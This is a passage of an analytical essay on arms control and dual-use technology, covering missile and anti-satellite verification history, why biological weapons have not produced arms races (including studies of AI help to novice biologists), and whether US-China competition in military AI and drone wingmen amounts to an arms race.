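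Over the next few years missiles and space rockets became less alike. Armed forces moved missiles into underground silos, and later onto vehicles, to protect them from attack. Many missiles came to use solid fuel, which can be kept in the rocket so that it can fire at short notice. Space rockets became larger, mostly kept their liquid fuel, and stood for days on well-known launch pads while crews prepared them. By 1971 American intelligence could easily tell the two apart. In the arms talks of the 1970s the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the superpowers signed agreements limiting intercontinental missiles in 1972 and 1979. Some later treaties included inspections of military sites but not of civilian space launches.

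Better reconnaissance satellites also helped, and by then the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States, which made a limit more attractive to it. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 estimate attributed the change to the rockets themselves, and that satellites had already found the launch sites in 1962. This is a good explanation of why inspections became unnecessary, but a weaker one of why the 1964 freeze failed. Their appendix records that the Soviet Union wanted to avoid a freeze while it was behind, and that American officials had privately decided that inspections of missile factories were not in their interest, because inspectors might learn about American warheads and decoys. The freeze might therefore have failed even if missiles and space rockets had looked nothing alike. The officials' worry also shows that inspecting a technology with few uses can be dangerous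 if those uses matter enough.

The change is not permanent either. Iran has launched satellites from a mobile launcher and tested a solid-fuelled space rocket, which makes its space programme look more like a missile programme. Having weapons that are easy to recognise also does not guarantee an agreement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga, 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*), although missile silos are as easy to recognise as they were in 1972.

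### Anti-satellite weapons, 1978 to 1989

In the 1960s satellites could do only a few things, and a satellite's orbit often revealed its purpose. Spy satellites usually passed over the poles, so that they could see new territory as the Earth turned beneath them. An American intelligence analyst concluded in 1969 that anyone interested could usually identify a Soviet spacecraft's type from public information. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, has no provisions for inspection because the United States was confident that it could detect serious violations itself. Neither superpower had much reason to cheat, since missiles could deliver nuclear warheads more cheaply and effectively.

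Engineers then developed spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock. A craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Meanwhile, satellites took on many more roles, such as guiding conventional forces, helping merchant ships navigate and surveying land. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Impact of Reagan’s Strategic Defense Initiative*, a panel that reported to President Gerald Ford concluded that nobody could enforce or verify a ban on weapons in space. Ford approved a new American anti-satellite programme in his last 48 hours in office.

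His successor, Jimmy Carter, wanted a ban that both sides could verify, and the superpowers held talks in 1978 and 1979. Soviet negotiators often asked to put the forthcoming Space Shuttle on the list of forbidden weapons. The Americans refused because they regarded the Shuttle as a civilian vehicle, but they struggled to prove that it would not attack satellites. They also suspected that the Soviet Union might hide weapons on ordinary satellites. The talks had stalled before Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, even though the same two governments had signed an agreement on missiles that June.

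In the early 1980s the Soviet Union proposed new limits on anti-satellite weapons, and the Reagan administration rejected them. Vaynman and Volpe list this as a failed negotiation, although their appendix describes only proposals and refusals. In a 1984 report to Congress, the administration argued that nobody could verify a complete ban because some systems built for other purposes could also destroy satellites. Inspections might help, but they would expose American space systems and could harm civilian uses of space. Further talks in the late 1980s also ended without an agreement. Meanwhile, the superpowers accepted detailed inspections of intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and of long-range missiles in 1991. That contrast supports the theory because the same governments were negotiating over different technologies.

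But Reagan's government may not have wanted a ban. The University of Oslo's *Mutually Assured Surveillance at Risk* summarises research by the historian Aaron Bateman, who concluded from declassified documents that Reagan rejected limits mainly because they might obstruct the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles. A laser in orbit that could destroy missiles could also destroy satellites. If Bateman is right, the overlap that mattered was between two military systems, which military-civilian distinguishability does not measure. Jervis's question of whether a weapon for defence can also serve for attack fits this case better. In terms of the stag hunt, a government that expects to gain more from arming alone than from mutual restraint will arm however well it can monitor its rival.

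The Carter administration's doubts about verification are better evidence for the theory than the Reagan administration's, because an administration that opposes a treaty has every reason to call it unverifiable. Carter wanted a treaty, yet at a meeting in August 1977 his senior officials acknowledged in private that verifying it would be extremely difficult. The dual-use problem was therefore real in the first round of talks. In the later rounds, it is hard to separate from Reagan's plans for missile defence.

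### How much the pattern proves

Although 23 of the 29 episodes support the theory, some of the episodes are weak evidence. The permissive zone has only two, and both concern American and Soviet technology for reaching or using space. In the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe count motor vehicles as strong support because no agreement has limited civilian trucks, which fighters can turn into weapons by mounting a machine gun on the back. But they found no attempt to negotiate such an agreement. They rated the absence of agreements on early rifles and hypersonic vehicles as neutral because they judged that other factors made arms control unattractive. Trucks seem to deserve the same rating, and without trucks the dead zone has three clear failures of arms control and one weak treaty.

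The scores also involve judgement. Chemical technology and biotechnology since 1953 have identical scores, with few military uses, many civilian uses, and little visible difference between the two. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put chemicals in the detection zone and biotechnology in the dead zone. They argue that the chemical industry had few secrets left by the 1990s and dropped its objections to inspection, whereas biotechnology companies had discoveries to protect and resisted strongly. This is a plausible account of both negotiations, but it uses their outcomes to decide what the theory should have predicted. The starting date is also debatable. The structure of DNA became known in 1953, but by Vaynman and Volpe's own account civilian uses multiplied only after scientists learned to modify organisms genetically in 1973, a year after the Biological Weapons Convention.

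The theory is hardest to refute in the detection zone, where its predictions are modest and fit several outcomes. The nuclear treaty had intrusive inspections, the 1925 Geneva Protocol against using chemical and biological weapons had none, and the missile freeze failed altogether, yet all three count as strong support. Vaynman and Volpe say that they do not think technology determines the outcome, and that they are isolating its effect while holding other things equal. But other things were seldom equal across 29 episodes spread over five centuries. Changes within a single technology, as with rockets, are more persuasive evidence than the total.

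The amount of evidence needed to show compliance is also partly a political question. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives the example of the 1963 nuclear test ban talks. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year while Washington asked for seven. Daley notes that each figure reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty the governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

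Daley thinks the two information problems can worsen each other through domestic politics. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict inspections, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of an agreement use that doubt to demand a stricter standard, and meeting it requires more intrusive inspections, which revive the fear of spying. Ambiguous technology therefore helps anyone who wants to present a rival as a threat, as Lupovici would expect, and any military service that wants to keep a weapon. But they can exploit only ambiguity that already exists, and few people would have believed that a Soviet missile silo was a space centre.

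### AI is not in the data

AI as such is not one of the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe are studying agreements about weapons, so they leave out technologies that can only serve as components, improve other weapons, provide support or help manufacture things. In their appendix they score a dozen such technologies as examples, and ten of them, including electricity, semiconductors and high-performance computers, would fall in the dead zone.

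Adding technologies such as electricity would have made the theory look stronger, since no international agreement limits them. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this would be misleading. States had little to gain from restricting electricity together, so we cannot infer from the absence of a treaty whether they could have verified one. For the same reason, the history of electricity is not evidence of whether rivals that wanted to limit military AI could do so. The closest cases in the data are drones and cyber weapons, which can both use AI and are both in the dead zone.

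In their conclusion, Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges". They think military AI will probably look like civilian AI from outside, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the code. Monitors would need access to a system's inner workings, which states would refuse because the same algorithms may run in other weapons and in commercial products. They expect this difficulty to remain even after governments better understand what AI can do. Their forecast is based on theory and is reasonable for software, but none of their 29 episodes tests it directly.

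Daley is less certain, because the computers that train the most advanced AI are easier to see than the software. A cluster of thousands of chips needs a large building, a lot of electricity and cooling, and parts from a concentrated supply chain. But one cluster may serve scientists, paying customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Counting chips may show what a state could do, but finding out what it is doing requires inspecting the work itself. Researchers have proposed ways to check this without revealing everything, including the layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). But better technology will not necessarily help. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman argued that new tools such as small satellites and AI can make inspection more useful for espionage as well as for catching cheats.

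Some authors conclude that the usual approach to arms control is unsuited to AI. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap, since AI is a general-purpose capability and the competition is over chips, factories and talent. Péczeli (2024) argues that arms control can manage competition in emerging technologies without limiting their development. Vaynman and Volpe likewise suggest that states restrict the use of technologies in the dead zone rather than their possession. The Geneva Protocol, for example, allowed states to make poison gas but forbade them to use it first, and armies can usually tell when someone has used gas. However, a state can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. Restrictions on the use of autonomous weapons would also be hard to verify, because a strike in which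 software chose the target may look exactly like one in which a person did.

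## Would advances in biology start a biological arms race?

The Geneva Protocol banned the use of biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further by committing its parties never to develop, produce or stockpile them. The convention has no inspectors, and Vaynman and Volpe place the field it covers in their "dead zone" for arms control. If dual use alone could drive rivals who fear each other into an arms race, we would expect one in biology.

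### The worry

Germs have mostly disappointed armies as weapons because they act slowly, behave unpredictably and may infect the attacker's own side. Advances in genetics, computing and AI could make biological weapons easier to acquire and more effective, so more governments might want them. Cross and Carus find versions of this argument in work by Kolja Brockmann and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and by Jaime Yassif and colleagues at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers.

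Once technology had started the race, the security dilemma would keep it going, because fear would spread the weapons further. A government that could not tell what a rival's new high-security laboratory was for would start a programme of its own in case the laboratory was for weapons. Cross and Carus cite the political scientist David Malet and the ethicists Emma Curran and Nir Eyal for the argument about fear.

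Some people who worry about a biological arms race do not think technology makes one inevitable. Yassif and colleagues recommend shaping governments' intentions so that they never decide to build biological weapons, which would be pointless if technology alone determined the outcome.

### Two dozen programmes

Cross and Carus, who have both written histories of state biological programmes, think an arms race is highly unlikely. They count only about two dozen countries with organised programmes since 1900. Seven countries had one between the world wars, and the number peaked at ten in the late 1970s. Most programmes employed fewer than 100 people, were short-lived and never produced an effective weapon. Only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have been able to spread germs over large areas. Only Japan has used biological weapons on a large scale, against China during the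 Second World War.

Cross and Carus argue that biological weapons have seen little use mainly because they are not very useful in war. After 1945 most programmes belonged to intelligence and security services, which were interested in assassinating opponents without getting caught. Rhodesia and South Africa used biological agents against guerrillas. Programmes like these give foreign rivals no military capability to match, and the rivals seldom hear of them.

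Scientists also persuaded governments to start biological weapons programmes. Frederick Banting, the co-discoverer of insulin, did so in Canada, Ishii Shiro in Japan and Wouter Basson in South Africa. According to Cross and Carus, such advocates knew that germs could in theory become weapons but had only vague ideas of how an army would use them, and some programmes had to look for a military purpose after they had started. Evangelista found the same order of events in American decisions on tactical nuclear weapons.

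The political scientist Michelle Bentley attributes the rarity of biological weapons to a taboo. Cross and Carus think governments readily give up weapons they consider nearly useless, and that this explains the taboo. They point out that the norms have come under strain in recent years without any increase in the number of programmes. Their argument is reasonable, but the two causes are hard to separate. Nearly every state with a programme has hidden it, so governments evidently expect condemnation to harm them.

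When President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, his advisers saw little need for such weapons because the country already had nuclear ones. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, also argued that a cheap way to kill large numbers of people would mainly help countries weaker than the United States. The usual theories of arms races do little to explain this kind of restraint, in which a leading power holds back because it expects others to copy it.

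### Why suspicion has not led to matching

Cross and Carus also reject the security dilemma as an explanation. Countries rarely keep stocks of biological weapons, and large programmes rely on factories that would make the weapons when needed. A government therefore has no way to tell whether it has caught up with a rival, whereas the British Admiralty could count battleships. A government also cannot deter anyone with a weapon it has to deny having. France, Britain and the United States all gave up biological weapons and relied on nuclear weapons.

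The stag hunt can model this with one change to the original payoffs, in which refraining is worth 4 if the rival refrains and 1 if it arms, and arming is worth 3 or 2. Suppose that a state can answer a germ attack with nuclear or conventional weapons, and so loses nothing by having no germ weapons of its own. Refraining alone is then worth 2, the same as when both arm. If p is the chance that the rival refrains, refraining is worth 2 + 2p on average and arming is worth 2 + p. The state should therefore refrain if there is any chance that its rival will.

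With these payoffs, Jervis's theory predicts no race, so the record that Cross and Carus describe counts less against the security dilemma than they suppose. Their conclusion depends on the payoffs staying as they are, and their opponents expect the payoffs to change. If new biology made an attack so effective that refraining while its rival armed was worth −2 to a state, the state would again need to be 80 per cent sure that its rival would refrain.

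Cross and Carus reply that biology has already advanced a great deal without starting an arms race. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000 two decades later, and the number of known biological weapons programmes did not rise. This is good evidence against the technological imperative. It is weaker evidence about the future, because cheaper sequencing does not make germs easier for militaries to control. A determinist who accepts Dafoe's version can say that biological weapons are still bad weapons, so competition has not selected them.

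### Arming against a German threat that barely existed

The Allied programmes of the Second World War look most like a response to a rival. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted to be able to retaliate if Germany used biological weapons. The American programme employed nearly 4,000 people at its height.

The Allies had badly overestimated the Germans, arming themselves against a biological weapons programme that barely existed. Hitler had forbidden offensive work on such weapons, although the SS did some in defiance of his orders. Western governments seem to have had no idea of the extent of the Japanese programme, which was killing people in China.

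An error of this kind is compatible with a security dilemma, but Cross and Carus think American officials accepted poorly sourced reports about Germany to justify a programme that leading scientific advisers already wanted. George Merck, who ran a pharmaceutical company, and the bacteriologist Ira Baldwin were among its influential advocates. The programme continued for 24 years after Germany's defeat, with the Soviet Union as its new justification. Fear of Germany probably explains the programme's timing and much of its funding, but not why it continued after 1945.

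When Ishii campaigned for Japan to build germ weapons, he reportedly cited the 1925 treaty banning germ warfare as evidence that it was effective, reasoning that governments would not otherwise have bothered to ban it.

### The Soviet programme after the treaty

By 1972 the United States had given up its biological weapons and was destroying its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention that year but secretly expanded its own programme, which suggests that the programme was not mainly a reaction to the American one. The Soviet programme lasted more than six decades and employed tens of thousands of people, far more than any other.

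Historians of the programme credit much of its expansion to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. He persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would matter in war and that Soviet biology had fallen behind. Military money could help it catch up. A new agency, Biopreparat, did much of the work under civilian cover. There is little evidence of how the army meant to use the results, and Cross and Carus note doubts that it had any doctrine for using them in battle. A large effort with such a vague purpose fits the institutional account well.

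Fear may still have played a part, because many people inside the programme believed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he changed his mind only after touring former American weapons sites in December 1991 and finding them disused. In 2000 the diplomat and historian Raymond Garthoff reported that around 1970 the FBI had used double agents to convince Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. If Garthoff is right, American officials helped to create a false threat that the Soviet Union then armed against, though it is unclear how much weight Soviet leaders gave to the deception.

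The American reaction to the Soviet programme is Cross and Carus's best evidence. The United States first accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention in a report to Congress in January 1984. In 1989 a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the scale of the work. The United States and Britain now knew that their main rival had built the largest biological weapons programme in history, but neither restarted its own. Instead, they spent more on biological defence and put pressure on Mikhail Gorbachev. In the dreadnought race, by contrast, the British government ordered eight ships on the basis of an exaggerated forecast.

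### American projects that looked offensive

Research on defence against germ weapons can look like preparation for an attack. On 4 September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ-production plant from equipment that anyone could buy, to see what a hostile group could do. Another agency planned to recreate a modified germ that Russian scientists had described.

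The government said that all this was defensive and therefore legal. The convention's first article bans germs "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, so whether scientists can legally keep a germ depends on why they have it. The article also bans weapons designed to use germs "for hostile purposes", but American officials could say that a model built to test defences had no hostile purpose. Critics answered that the United States would never have accepted this explanation from Iran.

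The timing made it worse, because that July the United States had rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to the convention, arguing that inspectors would not catch cheats and might expose American secrets. The United States had also not mentioned the three projects in the annual reports that the convention's members exchange to reassure each other. A few weeks later somebody posted anthrax to journalists and senators, killing five people, and American spending on biodefence rose from less than a billion dollars a year to several billion. The FBI eventually blamed a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory, who had died before he could stand trial.

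In 2002, a Russian analyst could have truthfully reported that the United States had rejected a treaty, built a model bomb and sharply increased its biodefence budget. Jervis would expect a spiral under these conditions. Yet no state is known to have started an offensive programme in response, though Russia probably had no need to, since by the American account the Soviet programme had never ended.

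### Who has a programme now

The U.S. State Department (2025) set out its latest findings on biological weapons in its April 2025 report on compliance with arms control agreements.

| Country | Finding | Grounds given |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme and is violating the convention | Russia absorbed the Soviet programme without dismantling it and is renovating a military institute that once worked on weapons |
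| North Korea | Has an offensive programme and is violating the convention | It has had some capability since at least the 1960s and has sent no annual report since 1990 |
| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research | Its military-linked institutes do dual-use research, including work on toxins |
| China | Its activities raise concerns about compliance | Its military medical institutions study toxins, and nothing shows that it destroyed a programme dating from the 1950s |

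The findings are less firm further down the table. The State Department admits that it still has difficulty telling some of Iran's medical and biodefence research from banned work, and it does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep the option of a weapon open.

Even if all the suspicions about Iran and China were right, four countries would have biological weapons programmes, down from ten in the late 1970s. Cross and Carus treat this drop as evidence that better technology has not made the weapons more attractive. But the two figures are hard to compare, because historians reached the figure of ten with decades of hindsight, helped by defectors, confessions and the fall of several governments. An analyst working in 1978 would have counted fewer. Cross and Carus also report that American intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet programme, and that intelligence methods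 mostly cannot find small covert ones. The number of programmes may well have fallen, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

The annual reports under the convention do little to settle the doubts. By December 2025, 189 states had joined, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2026). In 2024, just over 110 of the then 186 parties, about three in five, submitted a report. The State Department notes that China has reported every year since 1989 without mentioning its past weapons programme, and that Russia regularly says it has "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research.

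### The laboratories in Ukraine

Russia has made its own accusations for years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States began paying to secure dangerous germs in former Soviet institutes, and it later funded public health laboratories in Ukraine and elsewhere. The American embassy in Kyiv described the work publicly in 2020. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it claimed that more than 30 of these laboratories were secretly developing biological weapons, as the Kyiv Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard's last pass to Russia* recounts.

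The United Nations said in March 2022 that it had no information about any such violation. Russia then lodged a complaint with the Security Council, the only time a state has used that procedure, according to the encyclopaedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*. In November 2022 the Council rejected a Russian resolution to set up an inquiry, and only China voted with Russia. Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий* reports that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, was still complaining in 2026 that neither the United States nor Ukraine had answered Moscow's questions.

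In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing US director of national intelligence, released documents about American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries. In *Biolabore in der Ukraine*, the German journalists Belousova and Metzger found little new in them. The four pages of intelligence offered as evidence mainly listed Ukrainian institutes and building projects, many of them concerned with bird flu and swine fever. Within a week, the Russian state outlet Sputnik published *New Evidence Points to Military-Focused Biolab Research in Ukraine* (2026), in which the head of Russia's biological protection troops cited the release as confirmation of his charges.

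Cross and Carus argue that if suspicion caused biological arms races, years of Russian accusations should have led some other country to build weapons, and they know of none that has. Most governments, apart from Russia's allies, did not believe the accusations, so in Lupovici's terms the speakers failed to win over their foreign audience.

The test is less severe than it looks, because the United States and Ukraine know what they are doing in their own laboratories, and a false accusation gives them no reason to fear an American or Ukrainian weapon. The accusation should affect people who believe it, most of whom are in Russia. It could help to justify an existing programme there by persuading officials and scientists that they are only keeping up, much as Alibek and his colleagues believed in the 1980s. Nobody outside Russia can say whether it has done so. The State Department regards the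 renovation of the institute at Sergiyev Posad as a sign of Russia's ambitions, but the renovation would look much the same whether or not the accusation had helped to justify the programme.

### Skill that nobody can write down

Even a government that wants a biological weapon may fail to make one. Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who study weapons programmes, attribute many failures to a lack of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. Scientists can follow many written biology protocols exactly and still fail, just as a cook can follow a chef's recipe and produce a poor dish.

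Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, distinguished several forms of tacit knowledge. Weak tacit knowledge is knowledge that somebody could write down but nobody has. Somatic tacit knowledge is a skill of hand and eye that a person gains by doing the work many times. Communal tacit knowledge exists only in a group whose members know whose results to trust. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) credits James Revill and Catherine Jefferson with applying these categories to biological weapons, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley with identifying tacit knowledge as a binding constraint on weapons programmes.

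Even within the Soviet programme, it was hard to transfer a biological weapon from one site to another. Officials assigned a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, to produce a weapon that other institutes had developed. The plant received written procedures and experienced staff from the older sites, but it still took years to succeed. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and no government interference, but it never made a working germ weapon.

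Secrecy makes biological weapons harder to develop. Scientists in a hidden programme cannot publish, ask outsiders for help or move freely between laboratories, so their skills spread slowly and are lost when they retire. The Biological Weapons Convention may therefore hamper those who break it, even without inspectors, by forcing them to hide their work.

This counts against the technological imperative, because knowing the science is not enough to make the weapon. MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi went further in a 1995 article on nuclear weapons, arguing that if designers stopped practising for long enough, the weapons might in effect be uninvented. But tacit knowledge is a much weaker barrier for a large state than for a cult. The United States, Russia and China all have thousands of experienced biologists, and if these states hold back, it is because of what their governments want.

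### What AI changes

AI might supply some of the missing skill. Cross and Carus wrote in 2025 that AI's effect on the biological threat was still "untested and unproven", and that no public study had tested AI advice in a practical setting. Researchers have since begun to test it on ordinary laboratory work, but not on weapons.

AI greatly improves novices' performance on biology tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. The AI systems often did better alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not using the systems to their full ability.

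Hands-on laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. About 5 per cent of those with AI finished the series, compared with about 7 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI did help with one task, growing cells, which its users completed in less time and with fewer attempts. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show careful manual technique.

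OpenAI has tried to test tacit knowledge with multiple-choice questions whose answers it thought only people in the field would know. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model tested scored above 63 per cent, a strong score for someone with a doctorate, and that none scored above the 80 per cent that experts reached by consensus. But questions with written answers can test only the weak form of tacit knowledge, the kind that could have been written down.

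AI is most likely to erode that weak form. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI can already provide some kinds of tacit knowledge and help users solve problems through video and audio as they work. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, whom Cross and Carus cite as dissenters, argue that people have exaggerated the protection that tacit knowledge gives. Collins remains doubtful about the communal form. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), he and Simon Thorne argue that scientists judge which work to take seriously through conversations in small groups of experts, which language models cannot currently access. Much stronger models have appeared since the novices entered the laboratory in 2025, so the trial's result is a poor guide to what AI can do now.

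These studies are more relevant to terrorism than to arms races, because a state can hire experts. None of the trials measured whether AI helps an experienced team build something it could not have built before. The states most likely to benefit are those with competent biologists but no experience with weapons. AI would make a programme cheaper for them but would not give them a new reason to want one. It would affect an arms race mainly if it also made the weapons more useful, by making their effects easier to predict or confine, and nobody has publicly shown that it can.

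AI has already become a new source of accusations between governments. The State Department judged in 2025 that China could probably use public AI tools to advance work with weapons applications. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, said that Western laboratories were using AI to speed up the development of germs. He offered no evidence, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026). The American statement was about what China could do, and the same could be said of any country with internet access and good biologists.

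The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention made progress in August 2026 on creating a body to review new technology for them, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). They had five days of negotiation left before their proposals go to a review conference in 2027. Such a body could tell governments what biology and AI make possible, but governments would still have to judge for themselves what a rival's laboratory is for. The talks also cover verification, but the obstacles that blocked an agreement on inspections in 2001 remain.

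## What is driving competition in military AI

Governments are open about their AI-enabled weapons, whereas they hide their germ weapons. China displays AI-enabled weapons in parades, the Pentagon asks Congress for them by name, and Russia and Ukraine use them against each other. *US, China race to build AI weapons* (Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, April 2026) describes an escalating global arms race and names about a dozen countries taking part, including India, Israel, Turkey and Pakistan.

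### Is it an arms race?

Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that competition in military AI was not an arms race, at least in 2021. The United States and China met most of Wallace's conditions for one, because they had roughly comparable capabilities and each made its defence policy with the other in mind. They did not meet the condition on spending. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Private companies invested much more, but mostly in things other than weapons, so counting their money would have made the word "arms" even less accurate.

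Scharre also objected that AI is too general to be the object of an arms race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that scholars tend to agree, though some add that a broad technology race could contain an arms race in military applications. The spending argument therefore matters most for AI-enabled weapons, and the figures have changed since 2021.

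| US fiscal year | Purpose | Amount | Share of defence budget or request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI research and development (outside estimate) | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| 2026 | Autonomous and remotely operated systems (request) | $13.4 billion | about 1.3% |
| 2027 | Drones and defences against drones (request) | $75 billion | 5% |

The 2026 figure comes from DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*, and the 2027 figure from Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The rows measure different things, and many of the drones in the last two may contain no AI. Adding the $3.1 billion the Pentagon also requested for defences against drones brings the 2026 total to $16.5 billion. The 2027 request is about four and a half times that, an increase far above Wallace's threshold of 10 per cent a year.

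Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) calculated that funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that tests drones with the companies that make them, would rise by 24,070 per cent, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. Part of that increase is bookkeeping. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that nearly all of the new sum covers every unmanned programme in the department, including training and maintenance. Only $4.5 billion of it would go to "collaborative autonomy", according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*, compared with $14.4 billion for shooting down hostile drones.

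Congress has not agreed to pay, either. The Pentagon put all but $1 billion of the $54.6 billion into a reconciliation bill, which the Senate could pass by a simple majority. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, conceded in early December 2026 that this bill would probably not pass, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. The House's regular spending bill gives the group $1 billion (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Senate's adds $3 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That would still be several times the 2026 figure, but far less than the request.

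Wallace was writing about total military budgets, and the size of the latest US increase depends on what is counted. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1,073 billion, which is 28 per cent more before inflation than the equivalent figure of $839 billion in the committee's *Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*. But Congress also approved about $150 billion of extra defence money in the 2026 cycle, and if all of it is counted towards 2026, the increase is 8.5 per cent. The committee calls its bill the largest annual investment of its kind in real terms, but complains in the same passage that it amounts to only 3.22 per cent of national income, well below the Cold War average.

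An arms race requires both sides to be building up, and China's published defence budget rose by 7.2 per cent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. That is below Wallace's threshold even before adjusting for inflation, though outside observers think the published budget omits a good deal. By Wallace's definition, then, nobody can show that the United States and China are in an arms race. A looser definition leaves the question open. American programmes for autonomous weapons are growing much faster than ordinary modernisation would require, but it is unclear whether China is the reason.

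### The Beijing parade and the drone wingmen

On 3 September 2025 Xi Jinping, with Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un as guests, reviewed a parade in Beijing that included several drones built to fly beside crewed fighters. According to Frenkel and colleagues, the display alarmed Pentagon officials, who concluded that America's programme was lagging, and American officials pressed companies to do more. In March 2026 Anduril, a Californian defence start-up, began making similar aircraft in Ohio three months ahead of schedule. One defence official called this part of an effort to close the gap.

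The longer history of the American programme makes these events look less like a turn of Jervis's spiral than that order suggests. The US Air Force calls these drones collaborative combat aircraft, and Airforce Technology traces them to earlier projects such as Skyborg, which aimed to give several kinds of cheap drone the same autonomous control software.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2022 | The Air Force announces that it will pursue drone wingmen |
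| March 2023 | The Air Force secretary reveals a plan for at least 1,000 |
| January 2024 | Five companies receive initial contracts |
| April 2024 | The Air Force chooses Anduril and General Atomics to build test aircraft |
| January 2025 | Anduril announces its Ohio factory, with production to start in July 2026 |
| July 2025 | Satellite images show drone wingmen, or mock-ups of them, near Beijing before the parade |
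| September 2025 | The parade takes place |
| October 2025 | Anduril's aircraft makes its first flight |
| March 2026 | Anduril begins production |
| June 2026 | The Air Force awards production contracts |
| July 2026 | The first aircraft leaves the Ohio production line |

The first date comes from the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force exercises two Collaborative Combat Aircraft option awards*, and the factory's original timetable comes from Defense News (2026). The government had chosen its firms and Anduril had announced its factory before the parade, so the parade can explain at most why production began three months early.

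The Air Force had been planning since April 2024 to make the production decision during fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2024). The decision came in June 2026, within that fiscal year, though Anduril said that it, too, was months ahead of schedule, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril launches FQ-44 Fury serial production*. Frenkel and colleagues also mention a Pentagon request of over $13 billion for autonomous systems, which must be the $13.4 billion that officials had presented in June 2025, more than two months before the parade.

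Anduril also had a commercial reason to hurry. It was competing with General Atomics, and a company with a working production line looks like a safer choice than one without. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* notes that the Air Force had not yet said how many aircraft it would buy. The official's explanation and the commercial one can both be true, and nothing public shows how much each contributed.

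The programme began before the parade, so the parade cannot have caused it, but fear of China could have. Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary who launched it, liked to say that his priorities were China, China and China. He was worried about China's military growth as a whole, including missiles that could hit American air bases, rather than a particular Chinese drone. The Air Force was also short of aircraft. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A Fury CCA is Now in Production* (2026) describes the drones as a supplement to a historically small fleet, which would have needed replenishing in some form whatever China had displayed.

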